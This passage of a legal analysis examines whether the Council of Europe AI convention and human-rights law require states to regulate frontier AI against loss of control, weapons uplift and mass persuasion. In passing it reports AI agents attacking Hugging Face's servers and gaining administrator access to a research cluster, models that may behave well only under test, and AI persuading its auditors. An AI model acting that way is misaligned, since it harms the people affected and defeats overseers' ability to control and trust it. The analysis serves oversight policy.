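Italy argued that the residents had not shown that the pollution caused particular illnesses. The Court did not require this proof. It held that scientific uncertainty about the precise effects on a particular person "cannot negate the existence of a protective duty", because otherwise a state could escape the duty by denying the problem. According to Heri, this was the first pollution case in which the Court found a violation of the right to life. Italy should have:

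- assessed the nature and extent of the contamination, which the Court treated as its primary duty
- managed the risks that the assessment revealed
- investigated the effects on health
- acted against the illegal dumping
- given the people affected timely information

A government could follow much the same list for frontier models. It would start by finding out what the models can do, and could not wait for proof that a catastrophe was coming.

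But the comparison is limited, because experts disagree about whether some of the worst dangers from frontier models exist at all. In *Cannavacciuolo*, nobody disputed that the pollution harmed people's health, and the uncertainty was about who had become ill because of it. The case therefore supports a duty to investigate a credible danger better than it supports a duty to impose costly restrictions before the investigation has found anything.

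### The UN Human Rights Committee's view

The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant. In its General Comment 36 (2019), it interpreted the right to life more broadly than the *Osman* test does. It said states must take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable" threats, and may violate the right even if nobody dies. The Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage and climate change. It also called on states to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to private groups, which bears directly on weapons uplift.

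General comments influence courts and governments but do not bind them, and the Committee has applied this one cautiously. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), islanders complained that rising seas could make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee found violations of their rights to home life and culture, but not of their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from a future AI system. Scientists can roughly forecast how much time remains to act on climate change, but nobody has a comparable forecast for losing control of AI.

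### The argument from precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. All three are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their argument has four premises:

1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they cannot rule it out, and it would be irreversible.
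2. Under the precautionary principle in international law, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. The principle applies to dangerous technologies as well as to the environment.
4. The right to life includes a positive obligation to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, so precaution is part of that right.

They argue that states must therefore keep assessing the risks of AI and create a legal framework that covers public and private developers. They leave the specific rules to others. They also argue that the duty would cover a system outside human control, because the Court in *Budayeva* required protection from a natural hazard.

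The third premise is the least secure. Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and scholars who see a wide role for precaution. But they also acknowledge that some scholars confine the precautionary principle to the environment, and that a World Trade Organization panel in 2006 considered its general legal status unsettled.

Even where the principle applies, lawyers disagree about what it requires. It might permit a state to act on incomplete evidence, oblige the state to act, or forbid an activity until the developer proves that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues favour an obligation to act. They rely partly on a 2011 opinion about seabed mining, in which judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea required states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues also find it logical to make developers prove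 safety, but admit that this reading lacks enough international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in this way.

At least a weaker form of the conclusion can hold without the third premise. If the right to life already requires a state to investigate credible threats and regulate dangerous activities, a lawyer does not need a separate principle of precaution. *Cannavacciuolo* is a stronger basis because it is a binding judgment on the right to life itself, but it supports a more modest duty. A state would have to assess the danger competently and respond in proportion to what it found, which might or might not mean strict limits on frontier models.

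Druzin and colleagues correctly object that the convention "fails to specifically address" existential risk. But if they are right that states have a duty to regulate against extinction, the omission matters less than they suggest, because Article 4 would already apply that duty to every Party's AI activities.

The argument is probably strongest against the EU. Its courts treat precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers health and safety, and have held that the authorities must act once they learn of serious scientific information about a new product's potential risks. An EU court would so have more reason than most courts to read the Charter's right to life as requiring precaution. But the EU already regulates frontier models, so a claimant would have to show that the AI Act or its enforcement was inadequate.

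### Disputed probabilities: a worked example

Some critics reject precaution because they consider the benefits of AI concrete and the danger of extinction speculative. Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar John McGinnis, who would postpone regulation aimed at this danger until regulators know more. In reply, they cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle. Even he accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and its probability is unknown, provided that regulators choose the cheapest effective measures.

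Sunstein's approach helps a government decide whether to act, but it is less helpful when the government must choose between preventing an uncertain catastrophe and preventing a smaller, certain harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government of a country of 50 million people has the resources to deal with only one of two dangers this year. A frontier model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing an epidemic that would kill a million people, with everyone equally likely to be among the dead. Faulty software that sets drug doses will certainly kill a known group of 1,000 patients unless it is fixed.

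| | Frontier model | Dosing software |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm this year | 0.1% | 100% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths this year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk to each person exposed | 1 in 50,000 | Certain death |
| Severity multiplied by probability | Equal priority | Equal priority |
| *Osman* test | Probably not met | Met |

A rule that multiplies severity by probability ranks the two dangers equally, because 0.001 × 1,000,000 is 1,000. The *Osman* test applies only to the danger to the patients, because the authorities know who they are and that they will die soon. The epidemic threatens no identified person, and each resident's risk is small. If the software injured the patients without killing them, the multiplication rule would probably put the frontier model first, and the *Osman* test would apply to neither danger. The patients could still rely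 on other rights.

Assessing the risk one year at a time also obscures how it accumulates. If the annual chance stays at 0.1 percent for 30 years, the probability of at least one such epidemic is about 3 percent. Yet a government that reassessed the danger each year could conclude every time that it was not immediate.

The convention sets no formula for weighing severity against probability. A Party could therefore give extra weight to a disaster that kills a million people at once, because a country may not recover from it, or put the patients first, because their deaths are certain.

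Multiplying probability by deaths also gives very different results when experts disagree about the probability. If one expert puts the yearly chance of the epidemic at 0.001 percent and another at 1 percent, the expected deaths range from 10 to 10,000 a year. Depending on the estimate, the frontier model is a far smaller problem than the dosing software or a far larger one. This disagreement is a good reason to spend money on better estimates, which fits the Court's emphasis in *Cannavacciuolo* on assessing the problem first.

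A government can still be responsible for a risk that fails the *Osman* test. The European Court of Human Rights applies the right to life to road safety, where the average European's yearly risk of death is also low, though higher than 1 in 50,000. A state meets that duty mainly through general rules, such as speed limits and vehicle inspections, and does not have to identify future victims. If a government accepted the 0.1 percent estimate, the same reasoning would support safety rules for the frontier model.

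### How much discretion does a government keep?

A government could accept all this and still argue that it is free to choose its own measures. The Court gives states wide discretion in difficult social and technical fields, and considers their priorities and resources. A state that relied on voluntary testing could argue that its method was reasonable, and judges who know little about AI might hesitate to disagree.

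This discretion applies more to which measures a state takes than to whether it acts at all. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court criticised Italy for slow and fragmented work, for lacking a systematic way to identify the polluted areas, and for keeping evidence secret until 2013, but it did not prescribe a particular method of cleaning up the waste. When the Court reviews a state's decision, it also asks whether the authorities carried out appropriate investigations and studies.

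A government that had studied frontier risks seriously and chosen light rules would therefore be fairly safe legally, but one that had never examined the risks, or had ignored its own experts, would be in a much weaker position. So even a sceptical government has a legal reason to pay for independent testing.

### Victims, borders and future people

A state can owe a duty that nobody can enforce. The European Court of Human Rights normally hears complaints only from victims of the alleged violation, not from people acting simply on the public's behalf. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), all four individual women failed to meet the "especially high threshold" for victim status. The case succeeded because the Court let the association represent its members.

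An AI-safety group could not count on the same treatment. In *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights refused to let five associations bring claims under its climate rules because those rules apply only to climate change. It also rejected claims from some individuals who had not proved that they or their relatives lived in the polluted areas. Nobody can map the areas endangered by a frontier model in the same way. An AI-safety group could argue that AI, like climate change, threatens everyone and therefore deserves a similar exception, but it would be asking the Court to extend its case law.

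Jurisdiction is a further problem, because a model trained in one country could kill people in another. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the Court rejected a climate complaint by six young people from Portugal against 32 other states, because the applicants were outside those states' jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues point to a wider approach by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which considered in a 2017 opinion on the environment that a state can be responsible for significant damage abroad that originates in its territory. The UN Human Rights Committee also recognises duties of this kind.

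The narrow European rule may matter less for a global catastrophe, because a developer's home state must protect its own residents, and the catastrophe would threaten them too. The state also could not excuse itself by pointing to foreign developers, since the Court in *KlimaSeniorinnen* did not require proof that the harm would have been avoided if Switzerland had met its obligations. The gap is wider for a state that hosts no frontier developer, because it can control which models companies sell on its market but has no authority over training in California.

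Future people are harder to include in this framework, because someone who does not yet exist cannot bring a claim and human-rights courts have no settled way to count such people. General Comment 36 does refer to the right to life of "present and future generations", but in connection with the environment. The legal argument can do without future people, because human extinction would kill everyone alive. However, the law then leaves out what philosophers who worry about extinction often regard as its worst feature, the loss of all future generations.

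### Remedies that come after the harm

Article 14 requires Parties to provide accessible and effective remedies for human-rights violations resulting from AI activities, to the extent that their international obligations already require such remedies. Parties must also ensure that relevant information about AI systems with significant effects on human rights is documented and, where appropriate, shared with the people affected. That information must be enough for those people to contest decisions that the systems made or substantially influenced, and they must be able to complain to the authorities.

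But a person who fears that a laboratory's next model will be dangerous has no decision to contest, and probably cannot obtain the documents that would show the danger. If the person is right, compensation may come too late, and after a large enough disaster there may be no functioning court or company left to provide it.

A violation arguably occurs before anyone is harmed, when a government fails to regulate a serious threat. The European Court of Human Rights has examined complaints from people whose lives were at risk but who had not been injured. However, Article 14 of the AI treaty covers violations "resulting from" AI activities, so a government could dispute whether it applies to a complaint about the government's own inaction. The claimant might do better to rely directly on the European Convention on Human Rights or national law.

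The Court's slowness is another difficulty. The lead application in *Cannavacciuolo* was filed in 2014, and the Court ruled in 2025. It gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to introduce a comprehensive strategy, independent monitoring and a public information platform. Similar orders would suit frontier AI well, but at that pace a model that was dangerous when a case began would be obsolete long before the ruling.

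Remedies still help somewhat with prevention, because a developer that expects lawsuits or prosecution after a smaller accident has a reason to take more care. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must investigate lethal incidents short of extinction and hold those responsible to account. They also argue that developers who knowingly proceed despite a grave risk should bear greater responsibility. But a company may underestimate the risk, and no penalty could match the damage of a catastrophe.

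### Building rights into the system

An alternative is to make AI systems themselves avoid violating rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose this in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* for advanced systems that people may build in the future. Negative rights protect people from harmful interference, such as killing or the destruction of their property. Positive rights, which Bajgar and Horenovsky leave to the state, entitle people to something, such as education.

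Under their proposal, an international agreement would list the rights, starting with those that already have wide support. A system of adjudicators would decide whether an action violates them. Developers would use these decisions to train AI systems to predict how the adjudicators would rule, and the AI systems would discard any plan they predicted the adjudicators would reject. The adjudicators would handle only a small minority of cases directly.

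Bajgar and Horenovsky give two main reasons for choosing human rights. Governments that disagree about much else already recognise them, and a general rule against harming people could cover situations that no regulator had foreseen. For instance, an agent that followed such a rule would have discarded the plan to break into Hugging Face's servers, even if no one had written a rule about that company. The proposal might also unite people who worry about discrimination today with those who worry about catastrophe later.

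The difficulties are considerable, and Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge several of them. They offer no finished technical method, assume that future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their actions, and set military uses aside. A system trained to recognise violations may still commit them, which is a large part of the worry about loss of control. When a model helps someone develop a weapon, it may only answer a question, and the violation happens months later when someone releases a pathogen. The model would have to judge how likely that is, and the adjudicators would have to decide how much risk is too much. The worked example raises the same problem.

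The proposal also sets out future rules rather than interpreting existing law. Article 4 does not require developers to build human rights into their models' decisions, although a Party could require it.

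## What could its duties do about loss of control, weapons and systemic harm?

Human-rights law may oblige a state to act on frontier models, but it doesn't specify how. The convention's other duties are a little more specific. A government could rely mainly on Articles 8 and 12 for loss of control, Article 16 for weapons uplift and Article 5 for systemic harm. This section assumes that the convention is in force, that the government applies Chapters II to VI to companies, and that no exemption applies, so it does not cover military uses.

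### Loss of control

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control. The evidence so far comes from smaller failures. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, a leading developer failed for days to notice what its agents were doing. The attack did not show that people could not have stopped the agents once they noticed. A model that behaves well only when people are testing it would be a harder problem. Bengio and colleagues found that models now recognise tests more often, which makes such behaviour harder to rule out.

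Article 8 of the Council of Europe's treaty has the firmest wording that bears on loss of control. It requires each Party to have measures "to ensure that adequate transparency and oversight requirements" are in place, and those requirements must fit the specific contexts and risks. A regulator could reasonably conclude that an agent running code on its own, faster than anyone can follow, needs closer oversight than a program that sorts job applications.

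But oversight in this article mostly means supervising people. The explanatory report describes it in paragraph 63 as mechanisms that "monitor, evaluate, and guide activities" in the lifecycle, such as audits, certification, codes of practice and ethical guidelines. A developer could have all of these and still lack a dependable way to stop a running model. Paragraph 65 comes closer to addressing this, but it only encourages Parties to have systems designed so that people can oversee them effectively and reliably, and does not create a duty to do so.

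Article 8 also requires transparency. The drafters acknowledged that even an AI system's designers often cannot trace how it reached a particular result, so they treated transparency as a matter of degree that depends on the state of the art. A developer that cannot explain why its agent broke the rules has therefore not necessarily fallen short of Article 8, at least if nobody else in the field could explain it either.

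Article 12, on reliability, is weaker. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it requires states only to promote reliability, not to ensure it. The drafters went further in paragraph 87 of the explanatory report. They wrote that measures should aim to make AI systems "secure and safe by design", "like any other software system", and that developers should prioritise safety and security as core requirements throughout the lifecycle. A frontier developer that followed this advice could not leave safeguards until just before launch. It would also have to protect the model's parameters, because a thief who copied them could run the model outside the developer's control.

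The comparison with other software is imperfect, however. An engineer can largely work out what a payroll program will do by reading its code, but a frontier model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can reliably predict it by inspecting the parameters. A Party that took paragraph 87 seriously would therefore have to decide what evidence of safety to accept.

Paragraph 89 offers a better starting point. It recommends assurance schemes for "more open-ended risks", where rules alone do not give enough guidance. A Party could ask developers for a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Britain already requires safety cases from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A frontier developer would have to argue that its AI agents could not get past their controls, and an independent reviewer would look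 for mistakes in the argument.

### Constraints that a system cannot override

One sentence in paragraph 103 of the explanatory report reads almost like a specification for controlling advanced AI. Under it, human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The system should also respond to its human operator, and its overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

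The context is much narrower than the sentence suggests. Paragraph 103 explains Article 15(1), which gives people safeguards when an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. The drafters were thinking of systems that take or substantially inform decisions. If a benefits office stops someone's payments on a program's recommendation, for example, an official should be able to review and reverse the decision. Recital 73 of the EU AI Act contains almost the same sentence, and it concerns high-risk systems such as recruitment programs, not general-purpose models. Nothing suggests that the treaty's drafters meant the sentence as a rule for frontier development.

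Article 15(1) requires safeguards, such as a review, for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects, and each Party decides which effects are significant. A lawyer could try to stretch the article to cover frontier agents, since an uncontrolled agent on the internet might well affect many people's rights. Even then, it would not require a developer to build constraints into an agent that makes no decisions about anyone.

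Paragraph 103 is more useful as a template. A willing Party could copy the sentence into its own law, apply it to every frontier model and present the law as a way to carry out Article 8. The Party would have to turn the sentence into something a regulator could test. For instance, the law could require a developer to show twice a year that it can halt every running copy of a model within ten minutes, using controls the model cannot reach. The last condition matters because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July, and they might have been able to reach an off switch on that cluster.

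The people who can shut an AI system down also have to be willing to do so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI system with the wrong objectives could persuade the people who audit it. Their experiments concerned political opinions and charitable giving and did not test this danger. But they found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, which is a reason not to let one person, in conversation with the model, decide whether to keep it running.

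Paragraph 64 of the explanatory report suggests protecting employees from retaliation when they report misconduct, as "one option, in some cases". This may be one of the report's most valuable options for addressing loss of control. Employees are likely to learn that a company's controls are failing well before a regulator does, and a Party could protect them without having to settle any technical question about how to control a model.

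Even so, a Party that did none of this would be hard to fault. No article requires developers to be able to shut a system down. Article 25(2) calls for Parties to share information about significant risks "as appropriate", but sets no deadline or emergency procedure. Article 26 requires the national oversight body to have the "necessary powers", but does not specify a power to halt a system. The first draft, of June 2022, proposed a supervision procedure that could lead to a ban on a system, according to Stoyanova, but the negotiators removed it from the next draft.

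### How much do models help a beginner make a virus?

Weapons uplift differs from loss of control because the model does what its user wants. The danger depends on how much the model adds to what the user could do without it. Most tests of biological knowledge cannot measure this because they involve questioning the model but not observing people try to use its answers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to find out. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers,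 the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus common in gene-therapy research. Their only training was in safety and, briefly, in using AI models, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
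|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the first core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. The AI group did get further, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

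This is reassuring about mid-2025 models only up to a point. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and developers have released much more capable models since. The trial also tested beginners, and someone with scientific training might ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes. The researchers caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

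Real attackers would also face obstacles that the trial removed. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. The trial therefore supports the modest conclusion that these models probably gave most beginners limited help with parts of the work. A government cannot infer from it how much help a model released in late 2026 would give.

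The evidence of serious capability is clearer for cyberattacks. In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own risk framework, which none of its earlier models had reached. It said it would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI was judging its own product and may gain publicity by calling it powerful, but the designation also restricted what the company could sell, which makes it harder to dismiss as advertising.

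### Does the convention reach the supplier?

Making these weapons is mostly illegal already. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) prohibit states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and chemical weapons, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires states to outlaw efforts by private groups to acquire those or nuclear weapons. No comparable treaty bans cyber weapons, although the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention (2001) requires its parties to criminalize hacking. The AI convention can therefore add little to the law against attackers, and its value depends on whether it applies to the company that supplied the model.

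The company could argue that it has harmed nobody and that the attacker alone is responsible. Article 4 leaves this argument open to challenge, because it covers all activities in the lifecycle and the drafters listed supplying a system as one of them. But it creates no new human-rights obligations, and Stoyanova argues that it does not make existing ones more concrete. Those obligations generally require reasonable efforts, so a Party would not be in breach merely because a model on its market had helped a poisoner.

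Article 9 could support a liability law. It requires measures to ensure accountability for adverse impacts "resulting from" activities in the lifecycle, and the drafters added that those responsible for AI systems should consider the risks and act to prevent them. A Party could therefore make a company pay damages if it released a model without reasonable safeguards. Victims of an attack would still have to show that the model contributed to it, which could be difficult. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI completed the core tasks about as often as people with it, and a company's lawyers would surely cite such results.

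Article 12 is poorly suited to weapons uplift, because a model that gives a would-be poisoner correct instructions is reliable in the ordinary sense. The models in the trial often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which limited their usefulness, so a more reliable model would have been more dangerous. The article's references to security also do little about cyberattacks that use AI, because they mainly concern protecting AI systems themselves from attack. However, paragraph 85 also mentions robustness, and a Party could apply this to a model's safeguards, which are not robust if a user can get past a refusal by rephrasing the question.

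Article 16 bears most directly on the supplier, because it requires measures against "risks posed by artificial intelligence systems". The explanatory report gives some support for including criminal misuse in those risks, though a company might argue that the criminal poses the risk and the system does not. In paragraph 43, on democracy, the drafters describe malicious actors using AI to spread disinformation, and in paragraph 122, on digital literacy, they count "malicious or criminal use" among the harms to society. Neither passage is about weapons, but in both the drafters treat misuse by third parties as part of the problem the convention addresses.

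### Testing a model before its release

Article 16(2)(g) clearly allows a Party to require every frontier developer to test for weapons uplift before release. Under such a rule, the developer would test the model once with its safeguards off, to learn what it can do, and again with them on, to learn what the public could get from it. If the first test revealed serious uplift, the law could require stronger safeguards or restrict the model to customers whose identity and purpose the developer had checked.

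Choosing the test is harder. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during that time. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the trial ended. No company could repeat such a trial before every release. A company could quickly run a set of expert-written questions, but the trial suggests that good answers to them overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

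A sensible Party would probably use both. It could require quick tests for every release and pay for regular laboratory trials to check how well those tests predict real help. If the trials showed that models had begun to help beginners substantially, the regulator could tighten its rules without waiting for an attack. The convention permits this but does not require it, and a Party that accepted a company's own quick tests might still comply.

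Cyber capability is easier to test, because a model can attempt an attack on computers that the tester controls. The main problem is that the company often knows the results before anyone else. The convention does not require a developer to tell a government that its model has reached a level like OpenAI's "Critical". A Party could require this under Article 8, since a regulator cannot match oversight to a risk it does not know about. The Party could then pass the warning to other Parties under Article 25(2).

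The convention also covers only the AI part of a weapons project. Making a pathogen takes equipment and materials as well as instructions, and governments control the equipment and materials through other laws. For biological weapons, stricter checks on the companies that sell synthetic DNA might reduce the danger more cheaply than some restrictions on models. Much of a cyberattack, by contrast, is writing and running code, so a model can supply a larger share of what the attacker needs.

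### Evidence on mass persuasion

Systemic harm can occur without a crime or an accident. AI systems that changed enough people's opinions could alter how a democracy works, even if each conversation was legal and nobody had an obvious complaint. According to Stoyanova, the Council of Europe's 2020 feasibility study identified this as a gap in existing law, because human-rights law concentrates on harm to identifiable individuals. The drafters wrote Article 5 to address this gap.

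The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and the best of them received £10. The other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

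| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, but AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

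AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI system to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also poor at noticing a persuader's false claims.

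When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore probably matters most shortly before a vote, although someone who talks to a chatbot every day might experience the effect repeatedly.

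The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in each policy conversation. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time. The experiments show that AI can out-argue skilled strangers in text, but they did not measure votes and fall short of showing that AI can decide an election.

### What Article 5 could do

Article 5(1) requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. Article 5(2) requires measures that seek to protect democratic processes, including people's "ability to freely form opinions". Article 5 is the convention's closest match for systemic harm, and a fairly good one. The drafters listed what Parties may wish to protect, including political pluralism, free elections and fair access to public debate. They also recognised in paragraph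 18 that some effects could amount to human-rights violations "throughout the whole society".

Article 5 applies most clearly to covert foreign interference. If another government ran thousands of chatbots that posed as local voters, a Party could require platforms to detect them and developers to cut off the accounts. Paragraph 47 mentions cybersecurity measures against malicious foreign interference and measures against disinformation.

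Ordinary campaigning is much harder to judge. A political party that sends accurate arguments to undecided voters is doing what parties are supposed to do, even if an AI system writes the messages. Paragraph 48 confirms that Article 5 does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, including those on political advertising. A government with a broad power to stop "manipulation" could also use it against its opponents. There is good reason for the article's caution, but it leaves unclear when very effective persuasion becomes a threat to democracy.

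Disclosure is the convention's most specific tool against deception. Article 8 covers the identification of AI-generated content, and Article 15(2) requires Parties to "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Disclosure would help against fake voters but may do little about persuasion itself. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An early draft of the convention referred expressly to decisions free from undue influence and manipulation. The final Article 7 requires only respect for human dignity and individual autonomy, although the drafters linked autonomy to AI's capacity for manipulation in their commentary.

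If audiences cannot tell true claims from false ones, a willing Party could pass a law requiring developers to test how accurate their models are on political subjects during election campaigns. The law could also require them to publish any instructions that make a model favour or refuse certain positions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build the most persuasive systems could influence public debate by choosing what those systems will argue for. This risk to pluralism would remain even if every campaign had equal access to the technology.

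A limit on the length and speed of AI messages is the measure with the most direct experimental support. Imposing it on all chatbots would make them less useful for almost everything else. It would be more reasonable to limit only political canvassing, but a campaign could evade the rule by running a freely available model on its own computers.

Article 5 has two further weaknesses. Its first paragraph concerns systems "used" to undermine institutions, which does not obviously include a model that began to manipulate officials without being instructed to. The second paragraph refers more broadly to activities in the lifecycle, so it is the better basis for rules on that danger. The article also relies on governments to restrain themselves. If a president used AI to pressure judges, Article 5(1) would clearly apply, but the president's own government would be responsible for applying it.

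### Harm outside democratic institutions

Many systemic harms have little to do with democracy. If thousands of AI agents reacted to the same rumour and caused a financial crash, Article 5 would be of little use, because a bank is not a democratic institution. It would not obviously cover mass unemployment either.

The convention does little about these wider effects. In the preamble, the signatories state that the treaty is intended to "encourage the consideration" of wider risks, including those to health, the environment and employment. A preamble can help lawyers interpret a treaty's articles, but it does not create duties of its own. Article 19 creates a limited duty. Each Party must seek to ensure that important questions about AI receive public discussion and consultation, "as appropriate", in the light of their social, economic, environmental and other implications. Article 19 does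 not require governments to act on the results. Under paragraph 108 of the explanatory report, risk assessments may also take account of the environment and a system's likely benefits to society.

Article 4 could still arguably cover some of these harms through existing human rights. For example, many states have accepted a right to work under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights or the European Social Charter. But that right mainly commits governments to pursue employment policies, and it does not guarantee that any particular job will survive automation. A government that retrained workers and paid unemployment benefits would probably have met this duty, even if AI had transformed its economy.

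The table shows how strongly the main provisions bind a Party on each risk. The numbered paragraphs come from the explanatory report and are not binding.

| Risk | Provision | Strength of the duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Article 8, on oversight | Firm ("to ensure"), but each Party decides what is adequate | Developers need not be able to stop a running model |
| Loss of control | Article 12 and paragraph 87, on safety by design | Weak ("promote", "as appropriate") | No standard of evidence for safety |
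| Loss of control | Article 15(1) and paragraph 103, on constraints | Firm on safeguards for affected people; only advice on constraints | Not aimed at frontier development |
| Weapons uplift | Article 4, on human rights | Firm, but limited to existing obligations | No specific duty for suppliers |
| Weapons uplift | Article 16, on risk management | Firm on having measures; testing only "where appropriate" | No level of uplift that rules out a release |
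| Systemic harm to democracy | Article 5 | Moderate ("seek to ensure", "seek to protect") | No line between persuasion and manipulation |
| Systemic harm through deception | Articles 8 and 15(2), on disclosure | Firm on identifying AI content; weaker on notifying users | Labels may not reduce persuasion |
| Systemic harm to health, the environment or jobs | Preamble and Article 19, on public consultation | None in the preamble; Article 19 only requires Parties to seek public discussion | No duty to prevent the harm unless an existing right applies |

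## Could the Parties add safety obligations later?

Many of the gaps in the convention's duties exist because the drafters let each Party decide matters such as when testing is "appropriate" or how much oversight is "adequate". The Parties could later make some of those decisions together. In the preamble, the signatories foresee "further instruments" on specific issues. When the Committee of Ministers ordered the negotiation of a general treaty on AI, it also left room for additional instruments, binding or not.

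Governments could agree on a stricter reading of the existing text, amend the text, or write a protocol, which is a further treaty. Agreeing on a reading is quickest but cannot create new duties. An amendment can create them, but any Party can block it. A single Party cannot block a protocol, though the protocol binds only the states that join it.

### Agreeing on a stricter reading

Under Article 23(2)(c), the Conference of the Parties can make recommendations on interpretation that suggest meanings for legal terms (Council of Europe, explanatory report, para. 132). These recommendations are not binding, but the drafters saw them as a joint opinion of the Parties that each Party should take into account in good faith.

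A recommendation that every Party supported could carry more legal weight than this suggests. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider later agreements between its parties about its meaning. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that non-binding resolutions of the International Whaling Commission could be relevant to interpreting the whaling convention if adopted by consensus or unanimously. It refused to treat resolutions that lacked Japan's support as an agreement between all the parties.

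The AI convention does not specify how the Conference will vote on recommendations. The Conference must settle this in its rules of procedure, which it has to adopt by consensus, meaning that no Party maintains an objection. A government wary of rules on frontier models could therefore block majority voting before anyone proposes a recommendation.

If the Parties were willing, these four recommendations would do the most for frontier safety:

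- A system is "made available for use" under Article 3(3) once the developer's own staff use it for real work.
- A test of a model's hacking ability has the potential to interfere with human rights unless the developer shows that its isolation works.
- Testing before first use is always "appropriate" under Article 16(2)(g) for models above a stated level of computing power or capability.
- Further training that gives a model a new dangerous ability counts as a significant modification, so the developer must test the model again.

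Each of these is a defensible reading of the treaty's existing text. The first two would bring much internal deployment and many risky evaluations into its scope.

The Conference could not go much further. Recommending that Article 3(4) covers military training runs, or that Article 16 requires a licence for every frontier model, would go beyond interpreting the treaty. A Party that had chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies could also reply that the Article 16 recommendations did not apply to those companies. The Conference would need a separate recommendation on what makes such measures appropriate, and the Parties would probably disagree most about that.

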